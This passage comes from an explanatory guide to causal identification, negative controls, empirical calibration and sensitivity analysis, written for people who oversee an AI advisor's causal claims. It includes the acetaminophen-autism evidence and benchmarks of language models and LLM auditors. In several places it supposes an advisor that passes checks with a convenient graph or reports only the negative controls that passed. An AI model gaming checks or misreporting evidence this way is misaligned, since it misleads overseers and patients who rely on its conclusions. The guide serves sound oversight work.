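| Did not take it | 20% | 8% | 12% |

The inner sum gives the effect of clearing the infection. Averaged over the two equal groups, the death rate is 6.5% with clearance and 10.5% without. The outer sum applies the clearance rates. With the antibiotic, 0.8 × 6.5% + 0.2 × 10.5% = 7.3% would die, and without it, 0.2 × 6.5% + 0.8 × 10.5% = 9.7%. The antibiotic therefore saves 2.4 patients in 100, while a plain comparison of 5.8% with 11.2% gives 5.4, more than twice as many. The formula does not use frailty, but it requires that frailty has no effect of its own on clearance, which a doctor might well dispute.

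In Pearl's example, smoking is the treatment, tar in the lungs is M, and a hidden gene might cause both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer. The formula would measure the effect of smoking on cancer despite the gene, provided smoking causes cancer only through tar.

### Instruments and comparisons over time

An instrumental variable is something that shifts people into or out of treatment and is otherwise unconnected with the outcome. Suppose a rota assigns patients to one of two doctors. The first prescribes a drug to 70% of patients and the second to 30%, and their patients' death rates are 6% and 7%. With Z for the doctor, the estimate is

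Cov(Y, Z) / Cov(W, Z) = (6% − 7%) / (70% − 30%) = −2.5 points

This relies on four assumptions. The doctors must differ in how often they prescribe, which the records show. The rota must be as good as random. The doctor must affect survival only through the drug, so a doctor who also spots complications sooner would bias the estimate. There must be no "defiers", patients who would get the drug from the second doctor but not from the first. If all four hold, the estimate is the average effect among the 40% of patients whose treatment depends on which doctor they see, known as the local average treatment effect. This average may not apply to other patients, so an advisor that uses it to recommend the drug for everyone has changed the estimand.

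Duarte notes that the no-defiers assumption can't be drawn directly in a graph, although a missing arrow can show the assumption that the doctor has no other effects. A check that uses only the graph will therefore correctly find that an instrument does not identify the average effect in the whole population.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in one group with the change in another. If deaths fall from 9% to 6% in a region that adopts a drug and from 8% to 7% in a region that doesn't, the estimate is (6 − 9) − (7 − 8) = −2 points. The method also assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the drug, deaths in the adopting region would also have fallen by 1 point. The regions can have different levels of mortality, as these do, but nothing else, such as a new intensive care unit, can have changed the trend in only one of them. The assumption also depends on the scale. If deaths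 without the drug would have fallen by the same percentage in both regions, rather than by the same number of points, the effect is about −1.9 points. An ordinary causal graph does not encode this assumption either, so the advisor has to state it separately.

### What a checking algorithm takes in and returns

Proofs of identification rest on three rules known as the do-calculus, which Pearl introduced in 1995. In simplified form they are:

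- **Drop an observation:** P(y | do(w), z) = P(y | do(w)), if z carries no information about y once the arrows into w are gone.
- **Replace an intervention with an observation:** P(y | do(w), x) = P(y | w, x), if x blocks every back-door path from w to y.
- **Drop an intervention:** P(y | do(w)) = P(y), if w has no effect on y.

Deriving the back-door formula requires two of these rules. By ordinary probability, P(y | do(w)) = Σₓ P(y | do(w), x) · P(x | do(w)). If x is frailty, the replacement rule turns the first factor into P(y | w, x). The last rule turns the second factor into P(x), because the drug does not affect frailty at the time of prescription. No "do" remains, so we can calculate every term on the right from the records.

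A program can search for such proofs. *When does the ID algorithm fail?* (Shpitser, 2023) describes the standard one, the ID algorithm. It takes the effect in question and a graph of the recorded variables, with a two-headed arrow between any two that share a hidden cause. It returns a formula or reports failure. For the antibiotic, the graph is antibiotic → clearance → death, plus a two-headed arrow between antibiotic and death to represent frailty.

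The algorithm takes the outcome and every variable that affects it other than through the treatment, and groups variables that share hidden causes. Here clearance and death each form a group of their own. For each group, the algorithm then tries to "fix" every variable outside it, one at a time. Fixing a variable means working out from the records what would happen if somebody set it by hand. The algorithm can do this only if no other variable is both a consequence of that variable and linked to it through hidden causes.

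For the group that contains only death, the algorithm first fixes clearance. This deletes the arrow from the antibiotic to clearance, so death is no longer a consequence of the antibiotic and the algorithm can fix the antibiotic too. For the group that contains only clearance, it fixes death and then the antibiotic. Multiplying the two results and summing over clearance gives the front-door formula. The hospital drug directly affects death, and hidden frailty affects both, so the algorithm cannot fix the drug and returns a failure.

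The search is quick because fixing a variable only deletes arrows, so it never rules out a later step. It is also complete. In *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012), Huang and Valtorta proved that the three rules can derive every identifiable effect, as Shpitser and Pearl had independently proved in 2006. So if the search fails, no derivation from the rules exists, and two models with this graph could produce the same records but different effects. The drug may still work, and an assumption from outside the graph, such as parallel trends, may identify its effect, but the advisor then has to defend that assumption.

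Overseers should run the algorithm itself rather than rely on rules of thumb about when it fails. The algorithm was already correct, but Shpitser's paper corrects a published corollary that the joint effect of two treatments cannot be identifiable if the effect of one of them alone is not. He gives a graph in which the joint effect is identifiable and the single effect isn't.

### Two adjustments that the check rejects

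Analysts should not adjust for a consequence of the treatment, though they often adjust for everything in the records because they believe more adjustment is safer. Suppose the hospital in the antibiotic example had recorded frailty. Adjusting for frailty alone gives the correct benefit of 2.4 points. An analyst who also adjusts for clearance compares patients with the same frailty and the same clearance status. Among frail patients whose infection cleared, 12% die with or without the antibiotic, and the other three comparisons also show no difference. The estimated benefit is zero because the antibiotic works only by clearing the infection, and the adjustment removes that effect. The back-door criterion rules out adjusting for clearance because it is a consequence of the treatment.

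Adjusting for a common effect of two independent causes can create an association between them. Pearl illustrates this in *Causal inference in statistics* with two independent coin tosses. Once we learn that at least one coin landed tails, the tosses are no longer independent, because if the first is heads, the second must be tails.

Records that cover only certain patients can cause a similar error. Suppose half of all patients, chosen at random, receive a useless drug, and half of each group is severely ill. Severe cases die at a rate of 20% and mild cases at 4%, so 12% die in both groups. The hospital admits everyone on the drug for monitoring, but admits other patients only if they are severely ill. Among admitted patients, 12% of those on the drug die, compared with 20% of the others, so the drug appears to prevent two deaths in five. If the graph includes admission, the check rejects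 any analysis that adjusts for admission or keeps only admitted patients.

The check also catches common effects that the treatment does not cause. In the earlier example of exercise and cervical cancer, the path is exercise ← health-consciousness → smear ← lesion → cancer. The smear blocks this path unless the analyst adjusts for it. If the analyst does, also adjusting for health-consciousness blocks the path again.

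### A valid proof from a convenient graph

An advisor that leaves frailty out of its graph will pass this check, even in world B, because the check shows only that the formula gives the effect if the arrows in the graph are the only ones. Pearl wrote in 1995 that the purpose was "not to validate or repudiate such domain-specific assumptions" but to test whether they suffice.

More data cannot supply the missing half, and pairs like worlds A and B are the normal case. The causal hierarchy theorem, from *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020), shows that observational data underdetermine the results of interventions for almost all causal models, as *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises it. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) adds that, without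 causal assumptions, the observed distribution never determines all the results of interventions.

The data also don't identify a single graph. Suppose that a drug and mood are associated, but not among people who sleep equally well. The drug may improve sleep, which improves mood (drug → sleep → mood). Or people who sleep badly may take the drug and also be in a worse mood because of their sleep (drug ← sleep → mood). Statisticians call these graphs Markov equivalent because they imply the same independences, but prescribing the drug improves mood only if the first is correct. According to *The Causal Description Gap* (2026), the usual methods for learning graphs from observations can't distinguish between Markov equivalent graphs. Some methods can, but they need extra assumptions, for instance about the shape of the random noise.

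The overseer therefore has to examine the graph, especially what it leaves out. In his overview, Pearl stresses that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows. A chain of three variables involves seven assumptions: four missing arrows and three missing hidden causes. A graph with ten variables, 20 arrows and no hidden causes involves 115. Knowing the order of events settles 45 of them, since an effect cannot precede its cause, which leaves 70.

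An overseer could ask the advisor for a reason for each of the 70, and should focus on those the conclusion depends on. Software can find these by adding each missing arrow in turn and rerunning the check. In the antibiotic graph, the check fails if the antibiotic has any other route to survival, or if clearance and death share a hidden cause. In Pearl's agricultural example, farmers decide which plots to fumigate partly according to last year's eelworms, which nobody counted, yet three other eelworm counts are enough to identify the effect of fumigation on the oat crop. A hidden cause shared by the crop and one of these counts would make the effect unidentifiable, while one shared by the crop and another count would not. Unlike "no known link", a reason such as "the lab that measures clearance never sees the frailty assessment" gives a specialist something to dispute.

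Rival graphs give further protection, especially if the people who draw them have not seen the estimate. If two graphs lead to the same formula, their disagreement does not matter for this decision. If they lead to different formulas, the advisor can compute both. If the check fails under one graph but not the other, the verdict depends on the arrow on which they differ, and the overseer can ask the specialists about it. The graphs needn't agree on what the hidden variables are because, as Shpitser notes, identification depends only on which recorded variables the hidden ones connect.

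*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, a system meant to automate the demand for reasons. It uses GPT-4o to check a difference-in-differences study under eleven headings, such as parallel trends, spillovers and other policies introduced at the same time. Under each heading, it retrieves the relevant passages and rates how well they support the assumption, or returns "unknown" if it finds none. Zhang and colleagues planted 11 flaws, one at a time, in a short made-up study. ARGUS caught 8 of them, and a keyword search caught 2. In all three misses, the flaw was a deleted piece of evidence and ARGUS returned "unknown", so a human reader would still have known where to look.

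It did less well on published work. Across 26 economics papers, about 40% of its answers were "unknown". On five papers that two people had also assessed, 25 of its 33 completed ratings were harsher than theirs. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might be better calibrated. But even a perfect version would only measure how well a paper supports its assumptions, which could still be false.

### How well models choose and specify a strategy

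*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tests whether a model can set up an identification strategy for real data. It has 174 questions on 139 datasets from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. For each question, the model receives the data and a description of the variables. It has to name the strategy, the estimand, the treatment, the outcome, the variables to adjust for and any design-specific details, and then estimate the effect. The benchmark scores this specification separately from the estimate.

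GPT-5.3 named the right strategy for 81% of the questions, but got the whole specification right for only 38%. (Regression discontinuity, in the table below, compares people just above and just below a cutoff that decides who gets the treatment.)

| Strategy | Questions | Strategy right | Whole specification right | Median error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 94% | 60% | 10% |
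| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 95% | 11% | 21% |
| Adjustment for recorded variables | 40 | 40% | 30% | 4% |
| Instrumental variable | 22 | 86% | 36% | 50% |

The 38% makes the model look worse than it was. In 28 of the regression discontinuity questions, it used the wrong technical name for the effect at the cutoff, which need not change the analysis. Of its 33 wrong strategies, 24 came from one group of textbook questions about home visits to infants, where it mistook an observational dataset for a randomized trial and adjusted for nothing. The benchmark also accepts only one specification per question, although several may be defensible.

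Other errors were more serious. In 42 cases the model left out variables it needed to adjust for, and in 10 it included ones it shouldn't have, such as consequences of the treatment. One question was how the share of sisters among a man's siblings affects his views on gender roles. The original study used the sex of the next-younger sibling as an instrument, since that is close to random. The model overlooked the instrument and assumed the share of sisters was itself as good as random after adjustment.

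Yet 83% of the model's estimates fell within the reference study's confidence interval. An overseer who checked only whether each estimate looked reasonable would have missed many faulty specifications.

Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on invented datasets with stories that describe the causal relations. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, while the permeability of the subsoil, which nobody measured, affects both irrigation and erosion. All twelve models recovered the causal graphs from the stories almost perfectly, but they differed much more in judging whether the effect could be identified from the graph. The most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect could be identified when the graph did not support this, usually because the story contained an instrument like the subsidy.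 GPT-6 Astra did best, but Leban and colleagues report that even models that get nearly every identifiable question right decline to answer only about half of the unidentifiable ones.

An overseer can do this step with software instead of a model. Leban and colleagues determined the correct answers with two published programs, DoWhy and y0, which an overseer can also run on the advisor's graph. Getting the right graph is harder, because real data come without a story that truthfully lists every cause.

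### Whether a language model should supply the arrows

Researchers disagree about whether an AI system should propose causal relations. Those in favour argue that when the data cannot distinguish between two causal graphs, the missing information has to come from background knowledge, and language models have absorbed a great deal of it from the scientific literature. Supporters have asked models for the direction of single arrows, for whole graphs, and for starting points or constraints that a statistical algorithm then uses. Even in a critical review, *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that most of these studies report promising results and that models are notably good at recognising pairs of causes and effects in text.

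Wu and colleagues nevertheless think models' answers should play no part in determining whether an arrow exists or which way it points. They report that these answers change with word order, irrelevant details and the distance between two events in a text. They also show that researchers can inflate a method's score by putting parts of the true answer into the prompt, and they think this helps explain the favourable results. An algorithm that uses such answers as prior knowledge loses its mathematical guarantees. They would still use a model to suggest where an algorithm should search, as long as the data determine which graph scores best. In their experiments, this worked better than either the algorithm alone or earlier methods that used language models.

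Wu and colleagues' case is partly theoretical. Language models predict each word from the words before it, while a causal model predicts each variable from its direct causes. This argument is weaker than the experiments because, as they observe, any probability distribution can be written as a sequence of predictions. The argument shows that a language model is not guaranteed to have correct causal knowledge, but it leaves open how much a given model has.

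Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, object for a different reason. They argue that once a model has supplied some of the arrows in a causal graph, nobody can tell whether a relation in the final graph came from the data, a common belief in the training text or a hallucination. They propose that AI agents inspect data, explain methods and retrieve background knowledge, but keep every suggestion visibly separate from the results. A suggestion should enter the analysis only if a user or specialist explicitly adopts it as an assumption.

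Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, propose a compromise. The model answers narrow questions, such as whether changing one variable would change another, and a separate program uses the answers to update the probability of each candidate graph. They prove that the program finds the right graph quickly if that graph is among the candidates and the model answers correctly more than half the time. They present this as the restricted role that Wu and colleagues recommend, but the model's answers are still causal claims, and they determine which graph is selected. If the model has learned a common misconception, asking it repeatedly will not help. The evidence is also thin, because the right answer is always no in the larger of the two benchmarks, so a program that rejected every claim would score 100% on it.

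When no experiment will test an advisor's claim, the rule that Zheng and colleagues propose is the safer one, and it has little downside. Even a model that is often wrong can usefully suggest that the graph may be missing an arrow or a hidden cause. Adding either one only weakens the assumptions, and the overseer can rerun the check to see whether it matters. Deleting an arrow adds an assumption, so the overseer should accept that suggestion only with a reason that a specialist can verify without the model.

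## Testing assumptions indirectly with negative controls and placebo outcomes

Unconfoundedness concerns outcomes that never happened, so no dataset can confirm it. But a hidden trait that distorts one comparison will often distort others, including some where the overseer already knows the right answer. In world B the hospital drug is useless, and doctors are reluctant to prescribe it to frail patients. Frail patients also break more hips. Suppose that 6% of them and 1% of robust patients break a hip within a year, and that the drug cannot affect bones or balance:

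- treated: 0.30 × 6% + 0.70 × 1% = 2.5%, or 125 of 5,000
- untreated: 0.60 × 6% + 0.40 × 1% = 4.0%, or 200 of 5,000

The drug appears to prevent hip fractures, with a risk ratio of 0.625, the same as for deaths. The two ratios match exactly only because frailty multiplies both risks by six. In world A, where the groups are alike apart from the drug, both would break hips at the same rate. The hip fracture records therefore differ between the two worlds, even though the death records are identical.

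### Controls with a true effect of zero

Hip fracture is a negative control outcome here. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), a control outcome is valid if the treatment does not cause it and it shares the sources of bias that threaten the main result. A variable that nothing influences fails the second condition, so it is useless as a control. In a study of diet and disease, other foods would probably make good controls, as Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) note in *Interpreting observational studies*, but the last digit of a person's zip code would not.

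A treatment can also serve as a negative control. *The E-Value in Regression* (2026) describes a study in which children whose mothers took antidepressants during pregnancy had hazard ratios for autism of 1.35 to 1.46. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which two groups receive a diagnosis over time. The ratios were very similar when the mother took antidepressants before the pregnancy and when the father took them. A father's pills do not reach the fetus, so the more likely explanation is a mixture of genes, parental illness and home environment.

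A failed control shows that something is wrong, but it may not be the confounding that the overseer suspected. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out in *Negative controls* that measurement error, patient selection or missing data can also produce a false association. Or doctors might avoid giving the drug to patients with brittle bones. If brittle bones don't affect survival, this would distort the result for hip fractures but not the result for deaths. The control may also be a bad choice, as falls would be if the drug makes people dizzy and so affects their risk of falling.

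Passing a negative control test is weak evidence against confounding, often because the control outcome is rare. If a condition were twenty times rarer than hip fracture, with exactly the same confounding, the hospital would expect about 6 cases among the treated and 10 among the untreated. That gives a risk ratio of 0.6, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 1.7, so the advisor could truthfully report "no significant association" even if the drug does nothing and its whole apparent benefit is bias.

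Even a common control outcome can fail to reveal the bias if frailty barely affects it. Suppose frailty raises the risk of some condition from 1% to only 1.25%. The comparison is then about 54 cases against 58, too small a difference to notice, while the bias in the deaths is as large as before. Two biases in opposite directions can also cancel out in the control outcome but not in the main result.

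Negative controls can miss errors that hide a real effect. If the records miss half the prescriptions, a drug with no effect on hip fractures will still appear to have none, so the control passes. To catch such errors, Bots and colleagues suggest positive controls, which are treatments or outcomes with a known effect that the analysis should find.

Few researchers explain their choice of controls. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers in which 43.5% did not say which type of bias they were looking for, and only 4.3% explained why the control should share it. Before anyone runs the analysis, the overseer can require the advisor to name the type of bias, explain why the control should share it, and define what counts as a pass. Otherwise, an advisor with access to a whole hospital database could try a hundred control outcomes and report only the ten that passed. Averaging the controls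 does not solve this, because large biases in opposite directions can average out to zero.

### Effects that appear before the cause

Economists and political scientists use the term placebo test for an auxiliary analysis that looks for an association that should be absent if the design's assumptions hold. A convenient placebo is the outcome itself, measured before treatment, such as earnings before a training programme. Death can't be measured before treatment, so the overseer of the hospital drug could instead use hospital stays in the year before the prescription. The analyst repeats the main analysis with these earlier stays as the outcome, without adjusting for them.

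Suppose the patients who later took the drug had already spent less time in hospital than similar patients who did not. The drug could not have caused that difference, so adjusting for the other variables does not make the groups comparable. Adding the earlier stays to the adjustment may or may not fix this. If the test finds no difference, the groups had similar pasts, but they may still differ in ways too recent for the test to detect, such as frailty that began a month before the prescription.

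For difference-in-differences, the corresponding check is a pre-trend test, which compares how the groups were changing before the policy. In the example of the two regions, the estimated effect was −2 points. Suppose that in the previous period deaths had fallen from 11% to 9% in the adopting region and from 9% to 8% in the other. The adopting region was already improving faster by 1 point, and if that trend continued, it accounts for half of the estimated effect. The test can fail even when the regions would have had the same trend without the policy. This can happen if doctors heard about the policy early and began prescribing the drug, because the "before" period then contains some of the effect.

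Zhang and colleagues, whose ARGUS system audits studies of this kind, warn that an insignificant pre-trend can reflect low power. If the standard error of the 1-point difference is also 1 point, a test at the usual 5% level misses a true difference of that size about five times in six. The advisor should therefore report the interval, here about −3 to +1 points, so the overseer can see that it includes trends large enough to explain the whole estimate. Even a precise test covers only the period before the policy, so it would not detect the effect of a new intensive care unit that opened in the same month as the policy.

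### Independences that a graph implies

The missing arrows in a causal graph can have testable consequences. For instance, if a graph has arrows from smoking to carrying a lighter and from smoking to lung cancer, but none between lighters and cancer, it implies that the two are unrelated among people who smoke equally. A program can list every such independence in the advisor's graph, and the analyst can test each one that involves only recorded variables.

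When the data contradict a predicted independence, at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction is probably wrong, although the test doesn't show which. Poor measurement can cause the same failure. Heavy smokers carry more lighters and get more cancer, so if the records only distinguish smokers from non-smokers, carrying lighters and getting cancer will still be related among smokers.

If a graph passes the test, so does every other graph with the same implications. In the earlier example of a drug, sleep and mood, the test could rule out both graphs but could never show which one was correct. These tests also have little power when there are many variables and few patients.

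More cautious graphs have fewer testable implications. If the advisor draws an arrow from every recorded patient characteristic to both the drug and death, and lets those characteristics influence one another, the graph implies no independences among the recorded variables. The advisor is still assuming that no hidden cause links the drug and death, and this assumption is what distinguishes world A from world B.

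### Calibrating a result against many controls

With several dozen negative controls, an analyst can estimate how far the method typically misses. Schuemie and colleagues proposed using this to correct p-values, a procedure they call empirical calibration:

1. Run the same analysis on each negative control, and record the log risk ratio yᵢ and its standard error sᵢ. The true value is zero every time.
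2. Treat each yᵢ as a bias bᵢ plus sampling error, and assume that the biases follow a normal distribution: yᵢ ~ N(bᵢ, sᵢ²) and bᵢ ~ N(μ, σ²). Estimate μ and σ by maximum likelihood.
3. Compare the result of interest, y with standard error s, with that distribution instead of with zero: z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + s²).

Suppose that after adjustment for age and diagnoses, the hospital drug's risk ratio is still 0.625. Its logarithm is −0.47, and say the standard error is 0.1. The ordinary calculation gives z = −0.47 / 0.1 = −4.7, a result that chance alone would produce about three times in a million. Now suppose that the biases of 40 negative controls scatter around −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The calibrated figure is

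z = (−0.47 + 0.1) / √(0.2² + 0.1²) = −0.37 / 0.224 ≈ −1.65

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10. More patients would not rescue the result. With an unlimited number, the standard error disappears but the scatter of the biases remains, and z only reaches −0.37 / 0.2 = −1.85, short of the conventional −1.96.

Schuemie and colleagues tried this on three published analyses, which they first reproduced on similar databases. One was a cohort analysis that compared patients on isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, with other tuberculosis patients. The other two studied sertraline, an antidepressant. A case–control analysis compared earlier drug use in people with and without stomach or upper intestinal bleeding, and a self-controlled analysis compared each patient's time on the drug with their time off it. As negative controls, they used drugs for which the label, a standard reference book and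 the literature gave no sign that the drug caused the outcome. An unbiased method should give a significant result for about 5% of such controls.

| | Isoniazid and liver injury (cohort) | Sertraline and bleeding (case–control) | Sertraline and bleeding (self-controlled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls significant before calibration | 17 of 34 | 33 of 46 | 33 of 46 |
| Controls significant after calibration | 2 of 34 | 5 of 46 | 3 of 46 |
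| Estimated ratio for the drug itself | 4.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Its p-value before calibration | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Its p-value after calibration | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Isoniazid's results stood out from those of its negative controls. Sertraline's results were much like those of drugs that do not cause bleeding, so those analyses give little reason to think sertraline causes it, but they do not rule it out.

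In a large database, even a small bias can make an estimate statistically significant. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, a cohort study from October 2026, used 22 negative control outcomes. Their estimates were typically off by only about 6%, yet 10 of the 22 were significant before calibration. After calibration, none were significant, and neither were the estimates for any of the eight skin diseases under study.

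Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen objected in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016) that the method assumes the bias in the main result comes from the same normal distribution as the biases of the controls. Nobody knows how often real studies violate this assumption. A newly marketed drug, for example, may attract different patients from the older drugs that serve as its controls. In one of their simulations, the controls had an average odds ratio of 3 while the drug of interest had little bias. They also showed that calibration can make real effects much harder to detect, and concluded that its routine use was premature. They preferred to report random and systematic error separately.

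Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2016) replied in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* that no sensible researcher would continue after seeing every control come out near 3. They argued that controls scatter widely in real data, so the distribution probably covers the bias of the drug in question. They recommend leaving out each control in turn and calibrating it with the others. In their tests, about 5% of the held-out controls were then significant, which is the expected rate.

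They blame the study design for the loss of power. In a crude comparison of two painkillers, celecoxib and diclofenac, no ratio between 0.6 and 2.1 could have become significant after calibration, however large the sample. When they matched patients on their likelihood of receiving each drug, most of the bias disappeared, and calibration then made little difference.

The leave-one-out test shows that the controls predict one another, but an overseer needs them to predict the bias for a drug outside the set. Schuemie and colleagues concede that they have no evidence that the controls do so. Simulations suggest that calibration helps much less when the controls don't match the bias. In *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, the usual 95% intervals covered the true effect only 31% of the time when there was an unmeasured confounder. Calibration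 raised coverage to 79% or 91% with suitable controls, depending on the set-up, but to only 36% with unsuitable ones.

Calibration is a useful test for a claim of benefit. If the hospital drug's result does not stand out from those of 40 outcomes that the drug cannot affect, the overseer has a good reason not to accept the claim yet. But calibration also makes real harms harder to detect, so if the advisor says that a drug is safe because a harmful effect lost its significance after calibration, the overseer should look at the confidence interval.

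### Acetaminophen in pregnancy and autism

In September 2025 President Trump advised pregnant women not to take acetaminophen (paracetamol, sold as Tylenol), citing a risk of autism. A trial could settle whether the drug causes autism, but randomly assigning pregnant women to take a drug suspected of causing it may be unethical. *The E-Value in Regression* adds that the trial would also need years of follow-up and, because autism is uncommon, a very large number of women.

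The largest body of evidence comes from Sweden. *Acetaminophen Use During Pregnancy and Children's Risk of Autism* (Ahlqvist, Sjöqvist and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,480,797 children born between 1995 and 2019. The records showed acetaminophen use in pregnancy for 185,909 of them. Without adjustment, the hazard ratio for autism was 1.26 (1.22 to 1.29). Adjusting for the recorded confounders reduced it to 1.05 (1.02 to 1.08), or about 9 extra diagnoses per 10,000 children. An advisor that stopped there could have reported a small but statistically significant harm, based on data from 2.5 million children.

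Ahlqvist and colleagues then compared siblings whose mother had used acetaminophen in one pregnancy but not in another. Siblings share a mother, much of their genetic background and usually a home, so stable differences between families cannot bias the comparison. The hazard ratio fell to just under 1, with an interval from 0.93 to about 1.05. The associations with ADHD and intellectual disability also disappeared.

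There is independent evidence for at least one confounder that siblings largely share. *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a study in which mothers' odds of taking acetaminophen late in pregnancy rose by 11% for each standard deviation increase in their genetic risk of ADHD.

The sibling design replaces one assumption with several others:

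- **Nothing relevant changed between the pregnancies.** If the mother took the drug for a high fever in one pregnancy, the fever itself might have affected that child. Analysts still have to measure and adjust for whatever the siblings do not share.
- **One child's history does not affect the next pregnancy.** A mother whose first child is diagnosed with autism might avoid the drug the next time.
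- **Families whose pregnancies differed resemble other families.** Siblings with the same exposure contribute almost nothing to the estimate, so most of the 2.5 million children drop out of the comparison and the interval widens.
- **The records are accurate.** Women can buy acetaminophen without a prescription, and only 7.5% of the Swedish children were recorded as exposed, a low figure for such a common drug.

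Recording errors distort sibling comparisons especially badly. Suppose the drug doubled the risk, and the records for 100 pairs of siblings show use in only one pregnancy, but in 60 of those pairs the mother took the drug both times. If r is the risk without the drug, the expected number of diagnoses is 100 × 2r = 200r among the recorded users and 60 × 2r + 40 × r = 160r among the recorded non-users. The ratio is 1.25 instead of 2. Poor records might therefore explain some of the fall from 1.05 to about 1 in Sweden. They can't explain the earlier fall from 1.26 to 1.05, because both figures use the same records of exposure.

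Officials and scientists were split. In August 2025 the Harvard School of Public Health announced a review involving its dean, Andrea Baccarelli, which concluded that exposed children may be more likely to develop autism and ADHD. In September the US Food and Drug Administration moved to change the drug's label, while acknowledging that nobody had established a causal relationship. The European Medicines Agency left its advice unchanged. Some of the best evidence for a link concerns ADHD. The 2026 systematic review cites a study in which higher levels of acetaminophen in umbilical cord blood were associated with 2.25 to 2.86 times the odds of a diagnosis. Testing cord blood avoids the problem of forgotten or unrecorded pills, but it reflects only use shortly before birth. A dose-response pattern can also arise if the mothers who take the most acetaminophen differ the most from other mothers.

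Most of the newer evidence weighs against a link between acetaminophen in pregnancy and autism. CIDRAP's *Tylenol during pregnancy not tied to increased risk of autism in children* describes a later nationwide cohort with a hazard ratio of 1.03 (0.95 to 1.12) in the full population and 1.09 (0.91 to 1.27) among siblings. *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again* (Cunningham, 2026) reports another sibling study that found no link. *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review that found smaller apparent risks when it excluded the weaker studies.

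The sibling intervals are too wide to prove that the effect is exactly zero. The Swedish interval reaches almost to 1.05, so it barely distinguishes the adjusted result from no effect, and the later one allows an increase of a quarter. The main evidence against a large effect is that the Swedish association shrank each time Ahlqvist and colleagues removed more confounding. An overseer could reasonably conclude that the drug does not explain the original 26% increase. It is still unclear whether heavy or prolonged use carries a small risk, and advice to avoid the drug leaves some women with untreated pain and fever.

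### AI systems that audit assumptions

An overseer who wants an AI system to check for such problems needs to know whether the checker works. Zhang and colleagues tested the auditor ARGUS with flaw injection, which resembles the use of controls because the auditor should object to the study with the planted flaw and accept the clean version. Running on GPT-4o, ARGUS caught 73% of the original 11 flaws and raised no false alarms.

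The detection rate depends heavily on how the flaws are planted. In an early version, Zhang and colleagues inserted sentences containing the exact phrases the detector searched for, and it scored 100%. They then switched to rewriting passages in the natural language of a flawed paper or deleting the supporting evidence. On a larger set of 33 flaws, ARGUS caught 89% of the rewritten passages but only 45% of the deletions.

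An auditor that flags everything can also have a high detection rate. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 4.8, the system caught every rewritten flaw but flagged the clean version in 18 of 22 comparisons. Overseers should therefore test an auditor on sound studies as well as flawed ones, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

ARGUS's main problem on real papers was finding the evidence. In the five papers that two people also assessed, both found relevant evidence for 19 of the 22 items that ARGUS had marked "unknown". When its ratings were harsher than theirs, it had usually retrieved an irrelevant passage and treated the evidence as missing. A simple correction for this raised exact matches from 8 of 33 to 25, but answering "medium" every time would have scored 26. ARGUS also checks only whether a paper reports a pre-trend test, not whether the test had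 enough power to find anything.

*Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* goes further with ARA, a system that turns assumptions into tests the analysis code must pass before it runs on the real data. One AI agent proposes a study protocol and another critiques it for at least two rounds, both using versions of GPT-5.2. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then write the analysis code and generate synthetic datasets with a known effect. The assumptions hold in one dataset, and the system breaks one of them in each of up to three others, for instance by giving two regions different trends. The code must recover the effect in the first dataset and flag the violation in the others. The agents that write the code are not given the true effects and have up to 12 rounds to fix it.

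The researchers ran ARA on 33 questions from CausalReasoningBenchmark, once with the full question and once with a vague version, and compared it with a single script from Claude Opus 4.6. ARA never reported an effect in the opposite direction from the reference study, while the single script did so once. ARA's average error was smaller than the script's on the full questions (30% against 39%) but larger on the vague ones. It failed to produce a confidence interval more often, in 11 cases against 7 on the full questions and 13 against 5 on the vague ones. Some of those failures were crashes. In others ARA withheld a causal estimate, warning that the data lacked something the design required, such as an instrument or a negative control. An overseer would want such warnings, but nobody has checked how many were justified. A run on a full question cost about $13, compared with 15 cents for the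 single script.

Passing ARA's tests shows that the code reacts to the simulated violations, but the real data may still contain violations that it misses. If the hospital's records contain neither frailty nor anything that frailty affects apart from death, no diagnostic can detect the violation in world B, however well the code performs on synthetic patients.

Synthetic data can, however, show whether a negative control is worth running. The overseer can ask the advisor to repeatedly simulate 10,000 patients with hidden frailty as strong as world B requires, and count how often the control gives a significant result. With the numbers used here, hip fractures would reveal the bias in about 99 of 100 simulations, but the condition twenty times rarer would reveal it in only about one in seven. An advisor that cites a passed control as evidence should also report how often that control revealed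 the bias in simulation.

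## Sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding

A negative control can expose a hidden confounder, but a null result does not rule one out. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst accepts that a confounder may exist and calculates how strong it would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

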